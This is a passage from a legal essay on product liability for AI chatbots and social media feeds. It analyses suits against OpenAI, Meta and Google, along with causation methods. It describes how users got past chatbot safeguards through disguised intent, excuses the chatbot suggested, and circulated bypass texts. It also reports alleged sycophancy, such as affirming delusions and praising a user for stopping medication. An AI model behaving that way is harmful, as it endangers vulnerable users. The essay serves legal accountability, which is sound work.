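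Particle's *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide* reports that OpenAI relied on its terms of use, which require parental consent for users under 18 and prohibit questions about self-harm, and that it also pleaded comparative fault and Section 230. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

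Neither account is complete. OpenAI said in a statement that the complaint quoted selected parts of the chats, and the company filed the transcripts under seal. In December 2025 it added that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed.

### What OpenAI could have expected

The terms of use are weak support for a misuse defense. A company that forbids minors to sign up without consent, and forbids questions about self-harm, evidently expected both. In *Greenman*, the power-tool case that established strict liability in California, the court also refused to let manufacturers define the scope of their own responsibility, which companies try to do by contract through terms of use.

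The misuse must also be of an unforeseeable kind. Here, a distressed teenager confided in a chatbot that is always available, and OpenAI could hardly argue that this was highly extraordinary after building software to detect it.

OpenAI's better argument, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, is that Adam repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past its warnings. A maker can foresee that some users will lie and still be unable to recognize a particular lie. The parents themselves allege that OpenAI's moderation software gave the last image Adam uploaded a score of 0 percent for self-harm risk. This helps OpenAI, because it suggests that the software, at least, did not recognize the image as dangerous.

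The parents can use the same score to support their own case. A person who had read the preceding months of conversation would have understood the image immediately, but the software apparently scored it without that context. The complaint describes a similar mismatch in the model's instructions, which were to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users to clarify what they meant. If that is right, ChatGPT used what it remembered about Adam to personalize its replies but not to judge his intentions. That is a flaw in the adaptation rule, and it answers much of the argument about disguise, because the disguise could work only if the system ignored what Adam had already told it.

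### Invitation and discouragement

Foreseeability matters less when the defendant encouraged the dangerous conduct. In 1970, a Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers raced each other to catch him and forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The station argued that it was not responsible for their driving, but in *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), the Supreme Court of California upheld a verdict against it because the contest had created the risk that young listeners would race.

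The plaintiffs in *Lemmon* made a similar argument about Snapchat's speed filter, as did the victims of another crash in *Maynard v. Snapchat*. *Testing The Boundaries Of Product Liability For AI Products* (O'Neill and Damsky, 2025) summarizes the second case. The Supreme Court of Georgia let the claim go forward in 2022 because the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that the filter's design created a foreseeable risk of reckless driving. The *Maynard* plaintiffs sued only for negligence, probably because Georgia's strict liability statute covers only personal property sold as new.

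The contest and the filter offered everyone the same thing. A chatbot can encourage one user and discourage another, or do both to the same person, so jurors have to assess the whole record. In Adam's case, they would have OpenAI's figure of more than 100 referrals to help and his parents' count of 1,275 times that ChatGPT mentioned suicide, six times as often as he did. If both figures are right, there was roughly one referral for every dozen mentions. But the two sides counted different things, and a mention may have been part of a caring reply.

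OpenAI has used similar figures to defend itself over the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, in which the attacker killed eight people and then herself. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that, according to the company, ChatGPT refused the attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The attacker also wrote that she disliked the newer updates. A user's complaint that the product has become less cooperative is some evidence that it discouraged her.

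Totals like these reveal little about what followed each refusal. A refusal is a safeguard if it ends the subject, but if the chatbot then offers to keep talking about the same thing, the user learns to try again. The complaint describes that pattern with Adam. Jurors could learn more from the ten messages after each refusal than from the totals.

### Getting around the safeguards

OpenAI might also argue that a user who uses prompts to get around a chatbot's safeguards has modified the chatbot. The court in *Robinson* said that foreseeability does not matter when a third party consciously bypasses a safety feature, and OpenAI's account of what Adam did sounds a lot like that.

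However, the hole the employer made in the gate remained and endangered whoever used the machine next. A prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, and its effect usually ends with the conversation. If the software saves the user's excuse as a note and relies on it the following week, the workaround lasts longer, but the company's own software has extended it.

New York's courts also recognize an exception. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), a worker was hurt on a forklift whose overhead guard somebody had removed. The state's highest court let his claim proceed because of evidence that the manufacturer had designed the forklift to be used without the guard. Adam's parents similarly allege that ChatGPT itself suggested he might be asking about suicide for a piece of writing. When it later did not answer a question right away, he gave that explanation and it answered.

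Courts should distinguish between the different ways people steer chatbots. No court seems to have ruled on this, so the comparisons below are inferences.

| What the user does | What it changes | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again in different words after a refusal | The conversation | Ordinary use that the maker should expect |
| Gives an excuse that the chatbot suggested | The conversation | The forklift designed to run without its guard |
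| Pastes in a text that someone wrote to defeat the safeguards | The conversation | The deliberate bypass in *Robinson* |
| Downloads a model and retrains it to remove its safety training | The parameters | The hole in the gate |

Only the last is a modification in the ordinary sense. The third is the most favorable case for a company like OpenAI, but California's test would still apply to a California claim, and companies know that such texts circulate. If a widely shared text still works months later, its use is hard to call extraordinary.

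### Dividing the fault

If misuse and modification fail as complete defenses, the parties would argue over what percentage of the fault each person bears. Because Adam was a minor, jurors would compare his conduct with that of a reasonably careful person of his age, intelligence and experience. They might still assign him a share of the fault. OpenAI has said that people ignored his requests for help, so it may also try to assign a share to those around him.

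New Jersey's courts have refused to reduce awards in similar cases. In *Bexiga v. Havir Manufacturing* (1972), a young worker put his hand under a punch press that had no safety device. The court would not let the manufacturer blame him, because a safety device would have protected him from that mistake. The court applied the same reasoning in *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), where hospital staff knew that a patient was at risk of suicide. Because the staff had a duty to protect her from harming herself, they could not use her self-harm as a defense.

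California has not gone so far in product cases, and *Daly* points the other way. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the Supreme Court of California held that pastors who had counseled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to refer him to a professional. The court feared that such a duty would discourage people from offering or seeking informal counseling. OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT is more like the pastors than the hospital. But OpenAI is accused of designing ChatGPT to keep users talking, and nobody made a similar accusation against the pastors. The software that flags messages for self-harm also gave OpenAI information that a pastor would not have had.

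Even where courts let jurors reduce an award, the percentages of fault should reflect who influenced whom. Dana, the invented user discussed earlier, had a companion chatbot that saved a note that she disliked being told to see a doctor and later congratulated her for stopping her medication. Suppose her losses come to $1 million. A jury might first judge her fault for each thing she did by itself, then subtract the part that the chatbot's replies explain.

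| Dana's conduct | Share judged by itself | Part the replies explain | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked not to hear about doctors | 5% | None | 5% |
| Stopped her medication | 20% | One quarter | 15% |
| Told nobody for two weeks | 20% | Three quarters | 5% |
| Total | 45% | | 25% |

She receives $550,000 without the correction and $750,000 with it. No court has adopted this method, and jurors could only guess at the values in the middle column without expert evidence. However, the method does prevent them from counting the effects of the defect as the victim's fault.

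The company will argue that Dana was partly responsible for the replies because her messages made the chatbot agreeable. Her messages did affect what the chatbot wrote, but she is much less at fault than the company. Its engineers chose the rule in advance, knowing that users would react to the replies, while Dana did not know that a remark she made in the first month would shape medical answers in the fifth. Her influence on the chatbot should count against her only if she understood it, as a user who pastes in text to defeat the safeguards presumably does.

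### When the user harms someone else

Many of the newer suits concern people who never typed anything to the chatbot. Misuse is an awkward defense in these suits because the misuse was someone else's. California has let bystanders sue under strict liability since 1969.

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI in state court, and his estate sued in federal court. Both blame ChatGPT for feeding his delusions. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, the federal complaint alleges that the chatbot told him he was not crazy and convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him. It also acknowledges that he had struggled with alcohol after a divorce. In April 2026, Judge Seeborg refused to pause the federal suit, but he did not decide whether OpenAI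 owed anyone a duty or whether ChatGPT was defective.

The division of fault should differ between the two suits. Jurors can hold Soelberg's conduct against his own estate. His mother did nothing wrong, but her estate's award could still shrink, because in California each defendant pays for losses such as grief only in proportion to its share of the fault. OpenAI therefore has a reason to blame Soelberg in both suits.

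OpenAI also argues that it had no duty to protect strangers from its users. The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. According to Law360, OpenAI denies any duty to warn and says it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans. A survivor filed another federal suit in August 2026 (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

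The leading case on protecting strangers is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a university hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman readily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned her or her family, and he killed her two months later. The Supreme Court of California held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Four years later, in *Thompson v. County of Alameda*, the court refused to extend the duty to a county that had released a youth who threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighborhood.

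OpenAI relied on the limits of this rule in its Tumbler Ridge motion. It argued that it lacks the duty of a psychotherapist whose patient makes "a serious threat against a readily identifiable person". The comparison favors the company in some ways. A therapist is trained to judge danger and knows the patient, whereas OpenAI uses software to scan the messages of hundreds of millions of people. If that software wrongly flagged one in a thousand of 500 million users, it would produce 500,000 false alarms. A duty to call the police about each of them would seriously harm privacy.

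But *Tarasoff* is about failing to stop a danger that someone else created. The court in *Weirum* explained that a defendant needs no special relationship with the victim if its own conduct created the risk. The plaintiffs in the Soelberg suits say that ChatGPT made a man more dangerous by confirming his delusions. If they can prove that, the lack of a therapist's duty would not help OpenAI much. A plaintiff who says only that the company should have noticed a plan and reported it does need a duty like the one in *Tarasoff*.

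*Weirum* also bears on the Florida widow's argument, described in Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct. The radio station in *Weirum* had raised a First Amendment defense too, and the court answered that the amendment does not excuse physical injury "merely because achieved by word, rather than act". The Florida court can disagree, and a broadcast contest is a simpler kind of speech than a conversation.

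### The woman who reported her stalker

*Doe v. OpenAI* comes closest to the facts of *Tarasoff*. Jane Doe's complaint, filed in San Francisco in April 2026, concerns a former boyfriend who believed he had cured sleep apnea. Doe says that GPT-4o told him powerful people were watching him, scored him as a "level 10 in sanity" and wrote dozens of clinical-looking reports portraying her as abusive, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues.

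On August 28, 2025, OpenAI deactivated his account for activity related to weapons of mass casualty and rejected his appeal the same day. The next day it told him the deactivation was a mistake and restored his access. In emails demanding his paid subscription back, he sent OpenAI a link to one of the reports, with Doe's full name in it. On November 13, Doe wrote to the company, called him her stalker and asked for a permanent ban. OpenAI described her report as "extremely serious and troubling", and she says she heard nothing more. He then sent death threats, and in January police arrested him on charges of assault with a deadly weapon and making bomb threats.

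Doe had no access to his chats when she sued, so her account of them comes from what he sent her. Her account of OpenAI's emails is much firmer, and it describes a victim whom OpenAI could identify, which the plaintiffs in *Thompson* lacked.

She also claims negligent entrustment, which usually applies to someone who lends a car to a driver they know is drunk. The claim fits an online service better than most products, because a ladder's maker cannot take the ladder back from a reckless customer, but OpenAI can lock an account in seconds and had done so once. There is some tension between her describing the man's use as ordinary and foreseeable for the design claim and as misuse for the entrustment claim. Both can be true, because chatting and asking for advice are ordinary uses, while stalking someone with the results is not.

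Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that on April 13, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing in May and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs. OpenAI said it had suspended the account on April 8, when it first learned of the situation. That seems inconsistent with Doe's report in November, unless the company meant the man's impending release from custody. The order was temporary and did not establish that OpenAI was liable.

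### Blaming the machine

Defendants in these cases could try to blame the AI instead of the user. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The law leaves every other defense in place. A company can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, and present evidence that other people were at fault. OpenAI's main defenses in *Raine* would all remain available. The law will probably matter more for agents that send money or change files without asking anyone, because the company may then have no user to blame.

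A company can still get close to the forbidden argument by saying that nobody could have predicted what the model would do. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) argues that a chatbot's inventions are a foreseeable engineering risk, not random glitches. Its evidence is a calculation using a single attention head, the component of a language model that weighs earlier words when choosing the next one. The calculation represents four kinds of legal text as short lists of numbers. Given an unsettled question of law, the model produced six correct steps and then switched to an invented case, at a point that the arithmetic determines exactly.

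The calculation proves little about ChatGPT. The researchers chose the numbers, and they describe the model as a deliberate simplification of systems with billions of parameters. No one could use it to predict when a real conversation will go wrong.

Plaintiffs don't need that much precision, because foreseeability in tort law concerns the general kind of harm. A bottler can foresee that some bottles will explode without knowing which ones. OpenAI's admission that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations is better evidence of foreseeability than any calculation. It is harder to establish when the company learned of this weakness. Adam's parents point out that GPT-4o scored 100 percent on a self-harm test with single prompts and 73.5 percent on one with longer exchanges, but OpenAI published the second figure in August 2025, four months after his death.

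When a failure is predictable, users can also share the blame. Restrepo and colleagues direct most of their argument at lawyers, who have a professional duty to check every citation before filing it. A lawyer who knows that chatbots invent cases and files one anyway deserves a large share of the blame. The researchers also observe that a run of correct answers builds trust just before the failure, which means the user's trust is partly caused by the system. This is a poor excuse for a lawyer with a database of real cases at hand, but a much better one for a sixteen-year-old whose chatbot had been reliable about geometry.

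## Proving that the adaptation caused the harm

Before jurors can divide the fault between a company and a user, the plaintiff has to show that the product more likely than not helped to cause the injury. Nobody doubted that the saw had cut Osorio's hand, but depression, delusions and suicide have many causes, and all three occurred long before feeds and chatbots existed.

### General and specific causation

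A plaintiff must prove both general causation, meaning that this kind of design can cause this kind of harm, and specific causation, meaning that it did so in the plaintiff's case. Smoking can cause lung cancer, for example, but a particular smoker's tumor may have come from asbestos. Experts usually address general causation with studies of many people and specific causation with the plaintiff's own records.

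The general question is the same for everyone in a group of suits, so a court that rejects the plaintiffs' experts on it can end all the suits. In March 2026, the federal court for the Northern District of California excluded the general-causation experts in more than 100 cases over claims that heavy metals in baby food caused autism and attention-deficit disorder (Winston & Strawn, 2026). The federal social media cases are in the same district.

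The California social media cases survived this stage. State judges check whether an expert's opinion has enough scientific support, and in September 2025 Judge Kuhl let ten of the plaintiffs' eleven experts testify, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Must Face Expert Testimony On Harm* (2025). She barred them from discussing the companies' intentions. Bloomberg's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (2025) describes a hearing the next month, where a defense lawyer argued that only an expert can identify the medical cause of an injury. Kuhl asked where the line was between a distressed person who sees a doctor and one who does not. The answer will matter in the ChatGPT cases too, because a user can credibly testify that a conversation frightened him, but probably not credibly that it triggered a psychosis.

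Evidence about one product does not always apply to another. In a November order (Los Angeles Superior Court, 2025), Judge Kuhl accepted testimony about features that TikTok shares with other platforms as evidence about TikTok. That is reasonable for endless scrolling, which works much the same way everywhere. Chatbot memory varies more. Jain and colleagues found that the user profiles they tested made some models far more sycophantic but not others. An expert who has studied one chatbot's memory may have little to tell jurors about another's.

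### Collecting the records

Specific causation depends heavily on records, and the company holds most of them. A lawyer might collect them in this order.

| | Evidence | What it helps to prove | How it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chat or viewing logs | What the user saw, when, and what the user did next | The user deletes a chat or the company's storage period ends |
| 2 | Model version | Which parameters and hidden instructions produced the replies | The company retires the model or edits the instructions |
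| 3 | Stored memory | What the system had saved about the user on that day | New notes replace old ones |
| 4 | Ranking records | Which posts the feed considered and how it scored them | The platform changes its weights or never stores the scores |
| 5 | Internal experiments | Whether a different design changes what happens to users | They usually survive, but the company resists handing them over |

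The lawyer should request the logs first, because their dates determine which model version, notes and weights to ask for. But they should also demand right away that the company preserve everything, since the notes may change the next time the user logs in.

The logs also show the order of events. Dana, the invented user of a companion chatbot, had already stopped taking her medication when the chatbot congratulated her, so that reply cannot have caused her to stop. Her lawyer would have to argue that earlier replies had encouraged her to stop, or that a warning that night would have led her to start again before she needed the hospital. Only the earlier months of the log can support the first argument, and the second requires evidence of how she responded to advice.

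If a company destroys records it had a duty to keep, an American court can let jurors assume that the records would have hurt the company's case. The EU's new directive goes further by including presumptions of causation.

### Replaying a conversation

An expert who has the log, the model and the notes probably could not reproduce the conversation by typing in Dana's messages again. The model picks its words partly at random. Even with that randomness switched off, the order in which the company's computers add up numbers can vary with how busy they are, and the tiny differences that result can change which word the model picks. The company may also have edited its hidden instructions, or sent some of the original messages to a different model.

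The bigger problem is that Dana was replying to the chatbot. If its third reply is different in the replay, her fourth message responds to something the chatbot has not written, and the rest of the log no longer fits. A feed is even harder to replay because users have deleted some of the posts it chose from and the network that scored them has changed.

A more useful test is to regenerate the disputed reply many times from the same point in the conversation, with and without the saved notes. Clinicians who don't know which replies used the notes can then count the dangerous ones. Suppose the chatbot congratulates Dana in 400 of 1,000 runs with the notes and in 100 of 1,000 without them. About 100 of every 400 such replies would have occurred anyway, so the chance that the notes produced the one she received is about 300 in 400, or 75 percent.

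This test probably understates the effect of the notes, because both groups of runs start from five months of conversation that the notes had already influenced. To rerun those months without the notes, somebody would have to play Dana. A second language model could do it, as simulated users did for Williams and colleagues. The results would be decent evidence of how the chatbot treats people like her, but poor evidence of what she would have decided.

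With a feed, an expert may not need a replay. If the platform kept each post's predicted probabilities, the expert can recalculate the order under different weights, as in the invented example of Ana's feed. The recalculation is reliable for the next few posts but not for the next month, because Ana's reactions to the new order would have changed her history.

These methods explain the system's output, but Dana still has to show that the output caused her injury. Suppose her psychiatrist estimates that she would have had a 60 percent chance of avoiding the hospital if the chatbot had replied differently.

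*Chance that the notes put her in the hospital* = 0.75 × 0.60 = 45%

Each step is more likely than not to be true, but the probability that both are true is no more than 50%. Few trials will produce figures this neat, but a defense lawyer can make the same argument without numbers.

### From a group's risk to one user's case

A study that compares rates of harm under two designs avoids this chain because it counts injuries directly. In Dana's example, 10 of every 1,000 users in crisis suffered serious harm each year with full adaptation, compared with 4 of every 1,000 when the safer design detected the crisis. Dividing one rate by the other gives the relative risk.

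*Relative risk* = 10 / 4 = 2.5

*Chance that adaptation caused a given case* = (2.5 − 1) / 2.5 = 60%

Of the 10 people harmed, 4 would have been harmed anyway. The study cannot show who the other 6 are, so each of the 10 has a 60 percent chance of being one of them. With a relative risk of 1.5, the same calculation gives 0.5 / 1.5, or 33 percent, and a plaintiff with no other evidence would lose.

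The chance that an exposure caused a particular person's harm exceeds one half only when the relative risk is above 2. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1995), the Ninth Circuit, applying California law, required families who blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects to show that it had more than doubled the risk. The court accepted that a smaller increase might be enough with other evidence, such as proof ruling out alternative causes.

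The 60 percent figure also holds only if the safer chatbot would have noticed Dana's crisis. The detection software in the example is good, but it finds only 80 percent of people in crisis. If the jurors know nothing more, the chance that the safer design would have spared her is 0.80 × 60 percent, or 48 percent, and she narrowly loses. Her expert can find out whether the software would have noticed her crisis by running it on her log. The chance goes back up to 60 percent if the software flags her, and drops to zero if it misses her, because the safer design would then have done nothing for her.

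Averages also mislead when the product is personalized. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 users in crisis have saved notes that steer the chatbot away from medical advice, and these notes account for all of the extra danger.

| Users in crisis | Number | Harms with full adaptation | Harms with the safer design | Relative risk | Chance that adaptation caused a given case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With such notes | 200 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 86% |
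| Without such notes | 800 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0% |
| All | 1,000 | 10 | 4 | 2.5 | 60% |

The 60 percent average is wrong for every user in this group. Dana has such a note, so her figure is 86 percent, while a user without one has no case, although both could cite the same study. Drugs also affect some patients more than others, but a drug manufacturer sells everyone the same pill. Here the chatbot company's own software created the difference between users, and the company's records show which row each user belongs in.

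The danger is that an expert can keep dividing the group until some small subgroup fits the client. Seven injuries among 200 people could be partly due to chance. Jurors should give a subgroup more weight if the expert defined it before looking at the injuries and can explain how the notes cause harm, ideally with the frozen-conversation test.

The average can also favor the company. Suppose again that memory prevents 20 serious harms a year among users who are not in crisis. A study of all 1,000,000 users would then find a relative risk below 1, meaning that adaptation makes people safer overall, even though it put some people in Dana's position in the hospital.

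The formula counts only extra injuries. If adaptation brought on a breakdown in March that would otherwise have come in October, the yearly totals would not change. The chance that adaptation played a part can therefore be higher than the formula indicates.

No published study seems to give a relative risk of serious harm from a chatbot's memory or sycophancy, so lawyers in the ChatGPT cases cannot do this calculation yet. They will have to rely more on clinical testimony and the details of each user's life, as lawyers did in the first social media trial.

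### The case of K.G.M.

K.G.M., a California woman also called Kaley in court, was 20 when her suit reached a Los Angeles jury in early 2026. Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in a landmark social media addiction*, report that she began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and that she described being on social media "all day long" as a child. According to The Republic, she once used Instagram for more than 16 hours in a day. She blamed the platforms for worsening her mental health, including depression and suicidal thoughts. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, as defendants.

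Because Kuhl had dismissed the product claims in 2023, the jurors considered only negligence and negligent failure to warn. They did not decide whether Instagram or YouTube is a defective product.

Kaley's lawyers concentrated on endless feeds, videos that play automatically and notifications. Because of Section 230, Kuhl repeatedly instructed the jurors not to consider the content Kaley had seen. That instruction makes sense for endless scrolling, which is the same for every user. But it makes a claim about an adaptation rule very hard to try, since a ranking algorithm mainly affects users by changing which posts they see. The verdict is therefore better evidence about the fixed features around the feed than about the feed's adaptation to Kaley.

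Kuhl's November 2025 order, which sent the case to the jury, came somewhat closer to addressing adaptation. She pointed to evidence that "the manner in which Instagram interacted with K.G.M. over time" had contributed to the injury. She also refused to rule on features individually, because under California procedure a judge at that stage can dispose only of a whole claim. As a result, the verdict does not identify which feature caused the harm.

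The order required little evidence of specific causation from Kaley. Snap had argued that nothing tied its app to her injuries. Kuhl answered that Kaley had used Snapchat and that her expert, the psychiatrist Kara Bagot, thought its features could cause such injuries, so a jury could conclude that they had. Under that reasoning, a plaintiff with evidence that a product can cause her kind of injury needs to add only that she used it. If courts applied this to chatbots, almost any user with a credible expert on general causation would reach a jury. The evidence against the companies that went to trial was stronger, because Kaley had testified that Instagram's endless scroll harmed her and that YouTube's autoplay contributed to her addiction.

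TikTok's owner, ByteDance, argued that Kaley's troubles began before she joined TikTok. Kuhl ruled that the claim could still proceed because the jury could find that her later use of the app had made them worse.

### Two accounts of one childhood

At trial, Kaley's experts testified that people can become addicted to social media. Anna Lembke, a Stanford psychiatrist, said that about 40 percent of patients at the university's clinic for adolescents in recovery now come in with social media addiction, according to California Insider's *Defense Pushes Back on Plaintiff's Addiction Narrative in Landmark Social Media Trial*. This figure does not measure the risk to an ordinary user, because it leaves out everyone who never needed a clinic.

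Bagot compared YouTube to a machete that had cleared a path through the jungle for Kaley's other addictions, according to California Insider's *Social Media Is Changing Children's Brains, Expert Testifies in Trial*. The theory helped explain how YouTube could have contributed to the harm even though Kaley used it less as she grew older. It also makes each company's share of the harm hard to separate, because it implies that each platform made the next one more dangerous.

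The companies gave a different account of Kaley's history. California Insider reports that a defense expert named Krishna had interviewed Kaley for three hours and read more than 200 medical records going back to early childhood. Krishna argued that Kaley's anxiety came before her use of social media. Jurors also heard that she had used the apps to cope with trauma and would probably have struggled in the same way without them, according to Daily Journal's *Defense expert says plaintiff used social media as coping tool* (2026). Meta's lawyer Phyllis Jones showed the jury Kaley's texts and posts about her mother, along with videos of her mother yelling at her. Fortune (2026) reports that Jones referred Kaley nearly 20 times to a transcript of her earlier testimony that contradicted what she was telling the jury. Google relied on its logs, which showed that she watched YouTube Shorts, its feed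 of brief videos, for an average of about one minute a day.

Testimony from Kaley's therapists helped both sides. Victoria Burke, who treated her in 2019, said that social media use had been a contributing factor, according to Interaksyon's *Social media addiction trial takes new turn with therapist's testimony* (2026). A therapist who had treated Kaley for years never concluded that Instagram or YouTube was a root cause, according to Daily Journal's *Therapist says social media not primary cause of teen's mental health issues* (2026). Meta emphasized that the therapists had not blamed its app. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because Kaley testified that she had never told them about her overuse for fear that they would tell her to quit.

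The legal test made the jury's decision easier by not requiring it to identify the main cause. In California, a substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. A bad home life is therefore not a defense by itself, but the claim that Kaley would have had the same struggles anyway is, because conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it.

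The jurors deliberated for about 43 hours over nine days, according to Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026), and at one point told Kuhl they were having difficulty with one of the two companies. On March 25 they found both companies negligent, with ten of the twelve in favor on each question, one more than California requires. They awarded $3 million in compensatory damages, 70 percent from Meta and 30 percent from Google. After finding malice, oppression or fraud, they added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against Google, bringing the totals to $4.2 million for Meta and $1.8 million for Google.

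### Challenges to the verdict

Kuhl refused on June 9 to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) quotes her finding of substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed Kaley "regardless of any of the content found on that platform". The companies can still argue on appeal that Section 230 and the First Amendment bar the claims, and the appeals court will decide those legal questions afresh. Meta filed its notice of appeal on July 7, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame for social* (2026), and YouTube filed its own on July 13. Neither notice contained the companies' arguments, which come in later filings.

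In *Comments on the Jury Verdict in the Los Angeles Social Media Addiction*, the law professor Eric Goldman (2026) doubts both that social media caused the harm and that the legal theory is sound. He points out that the plaintiff, Kaley, had a life full of trauma and that some evidence suggested social media had helped her cope with it. He expects most or all of the other plaintiffs to have similar histories. He also calls the line between a platform's design and its publishing decisions "illusory".

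He is right that trauma will come up in almost every case, but it can help either side. It is a rival explanation for the injury, and it can also explain why the product was so dangerous to this user. Tort law makes defendants take their victims as they find them, so a company that worsens an existing illness is liable for the worsening. With an adaptive feed, the two explanations may even be connected, since a girl who is unhappy at home may pause longer over certain posts, and the feed will then show her more of them. Kuhl has refused to exclude evidence of other causes, such as sexual assault, in later cases, according to Daily Journal's *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial* (2026). That seems fair, since jurors cannot judge a worsening without knowing what came before, though some plaintiffs may drop their suits to avoid having strangers discuss their trauma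 in open court.

Mike Masnick disputes the causal claim in Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta Should Understand What* (2026). He imagines an Instagram with the same endless scroll, autoplay and recommendations, on which every post is a video of paint drying. He argues that nobody would become addicted to it, and concludes that the features do harm only through the content. The New York judges who imagined the Buffalo gunman watching cat videos made a similar argument.

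The thought experiment proves that content is necessary for the harm, but the design may be a necessary cause too. Bad brakes can cause a crash even though the crash also requires someone to drive the car. A fairer test would keep the posts and remove the endless scroll and autoplay, to see whether young users spend less time on the app and feel better. Meta and Google could run that test. The experiment by Stray and colleagues can't replace it, because they studied adults and left the scrolling in place.

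Masnick's point is much stronger against the ranking itself, because any harm the ranking does comes from how it chooses among posts. Plaintiffs who center a case on adaptation will struggle to prove causation without discussing the content that Kuhl told Kaley's jury to ignore.

### The trials that did not happen

The next plaintiff, a Florida minor known as R.K.C., settled confidentially with Google, TikTok and Snap. On July 22, 2026, days before jury selection, he dropped his claims against Meta without receiving any money from it. Meta had argued that he opened his Instagram and Facebook accounts only about six months before he sued and averaged 8.5 minutes a day on one and 1.9 minutes on the other, according to Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy, not destiny* (2026).

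If those figures are right, he had a weak case on specific causation, however strong the evidence on general causation. Any injury that began before he opened the accounts could count only to the extent that Meta's apps made it worse. Jessica Nall, a litigator the newspaper interviewed, thought limited use would not defeat a claim by itself. But a plaintiff who spent only a few minutes a day on an app can hardly blame endless scrolling, and may have to blame particular harmful posts instead, which would make it easier for the company to raise a Section 230 defense. The dismissal did not decide any of these questions. Goldman told the newspaper he was shocked that Meta had been willing to bear the cost of a trial alone rather than pay a small settlement.

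Kuhl combined the next two cases into one trial, and jury selection began on October 28. Claims Journal's *Snap Finalizing Settlement to Avoid LA Trial on Addiction Claims* (2026) identifies the plaintiffs as S.J., a 16-year-old from Illinois, and K.D.B., an 18-year-old from Mississippi. Both said heavy use of Snapchat and other platforms had contributed to their depression, anxiety and eating disorders. The companies had wanted jurors to hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, a dispute covered in Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*.

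No jury heard either side. TikTok and YouTube had already settled, and Meta settled with S.J. and then, on October 30, with K.D.B. On November 2, two days before opening statements, Snap settled too (Kitson, 2026, *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta*). The terms are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the companies were motivated by fear of the evidence on causation and how much by a wish to keep their executives off the witness stand. Mark Zuckerberg and Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, had both expected to testify. Kaley's $6 million is still the only jury award in the Los Angeles cases, and another group of trials is due in 2027.

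## Fixing the date of the defect in a product that keeps changing

Kaley's jury considered about fourteen years of use, during which Instagram and YouTube changed many times. Her claims were for negligence, so the jurors could look at what the companies did at any point. Strict liability usually requires the plaintiff to show that the product was already defective when the maker sold it. That rule protects makers from blame for what happens to their goods afterward, such as a ladder rusting in its owner's yard, but it works badly when the maker keeps changing the product after the sale.

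### A chatbot that was harmless at sign-up

Suppose that Dana had this history with her companion chatbot in 2027.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 10 | The company releases the chatbot |
| February 1 | Dana signs up |
| March 1 | The chatbot saves a note that she dislikes being told to see a doctor |
| May 1 | An update gives saved notes more influence on replies |
| June 20 | An update changes the app's colors |
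| July 1 | The chatbot congratulates Dana for stopping her medication |
| July 15 | Dana goes into the hospital |

On February 1 the chatbot had no notes about Dana, and it would probably have answered the same message by telling her to call her doctor. The company can argue that it supplied a safe product and that the danger came later.

Courts have long dealt with defects that take time to cause harm. Chester Vandermark had owned his new Ford for about six weeks when, by his account, the brakes made him lose control of it. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964), the Supreme Court of California held that a jury could infer that the defect was there when he took delivery. Dana can make the same argument about the adaptation rule, because on February 1 the software was already set to save and follow remarks like hers, although she had not yet made any.

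This argument does not help her with the May 1 update, which did not exist when she signed up. If the July reply would have been safe without the update, the version she signed up for did not hurt her.

### Three possible dates

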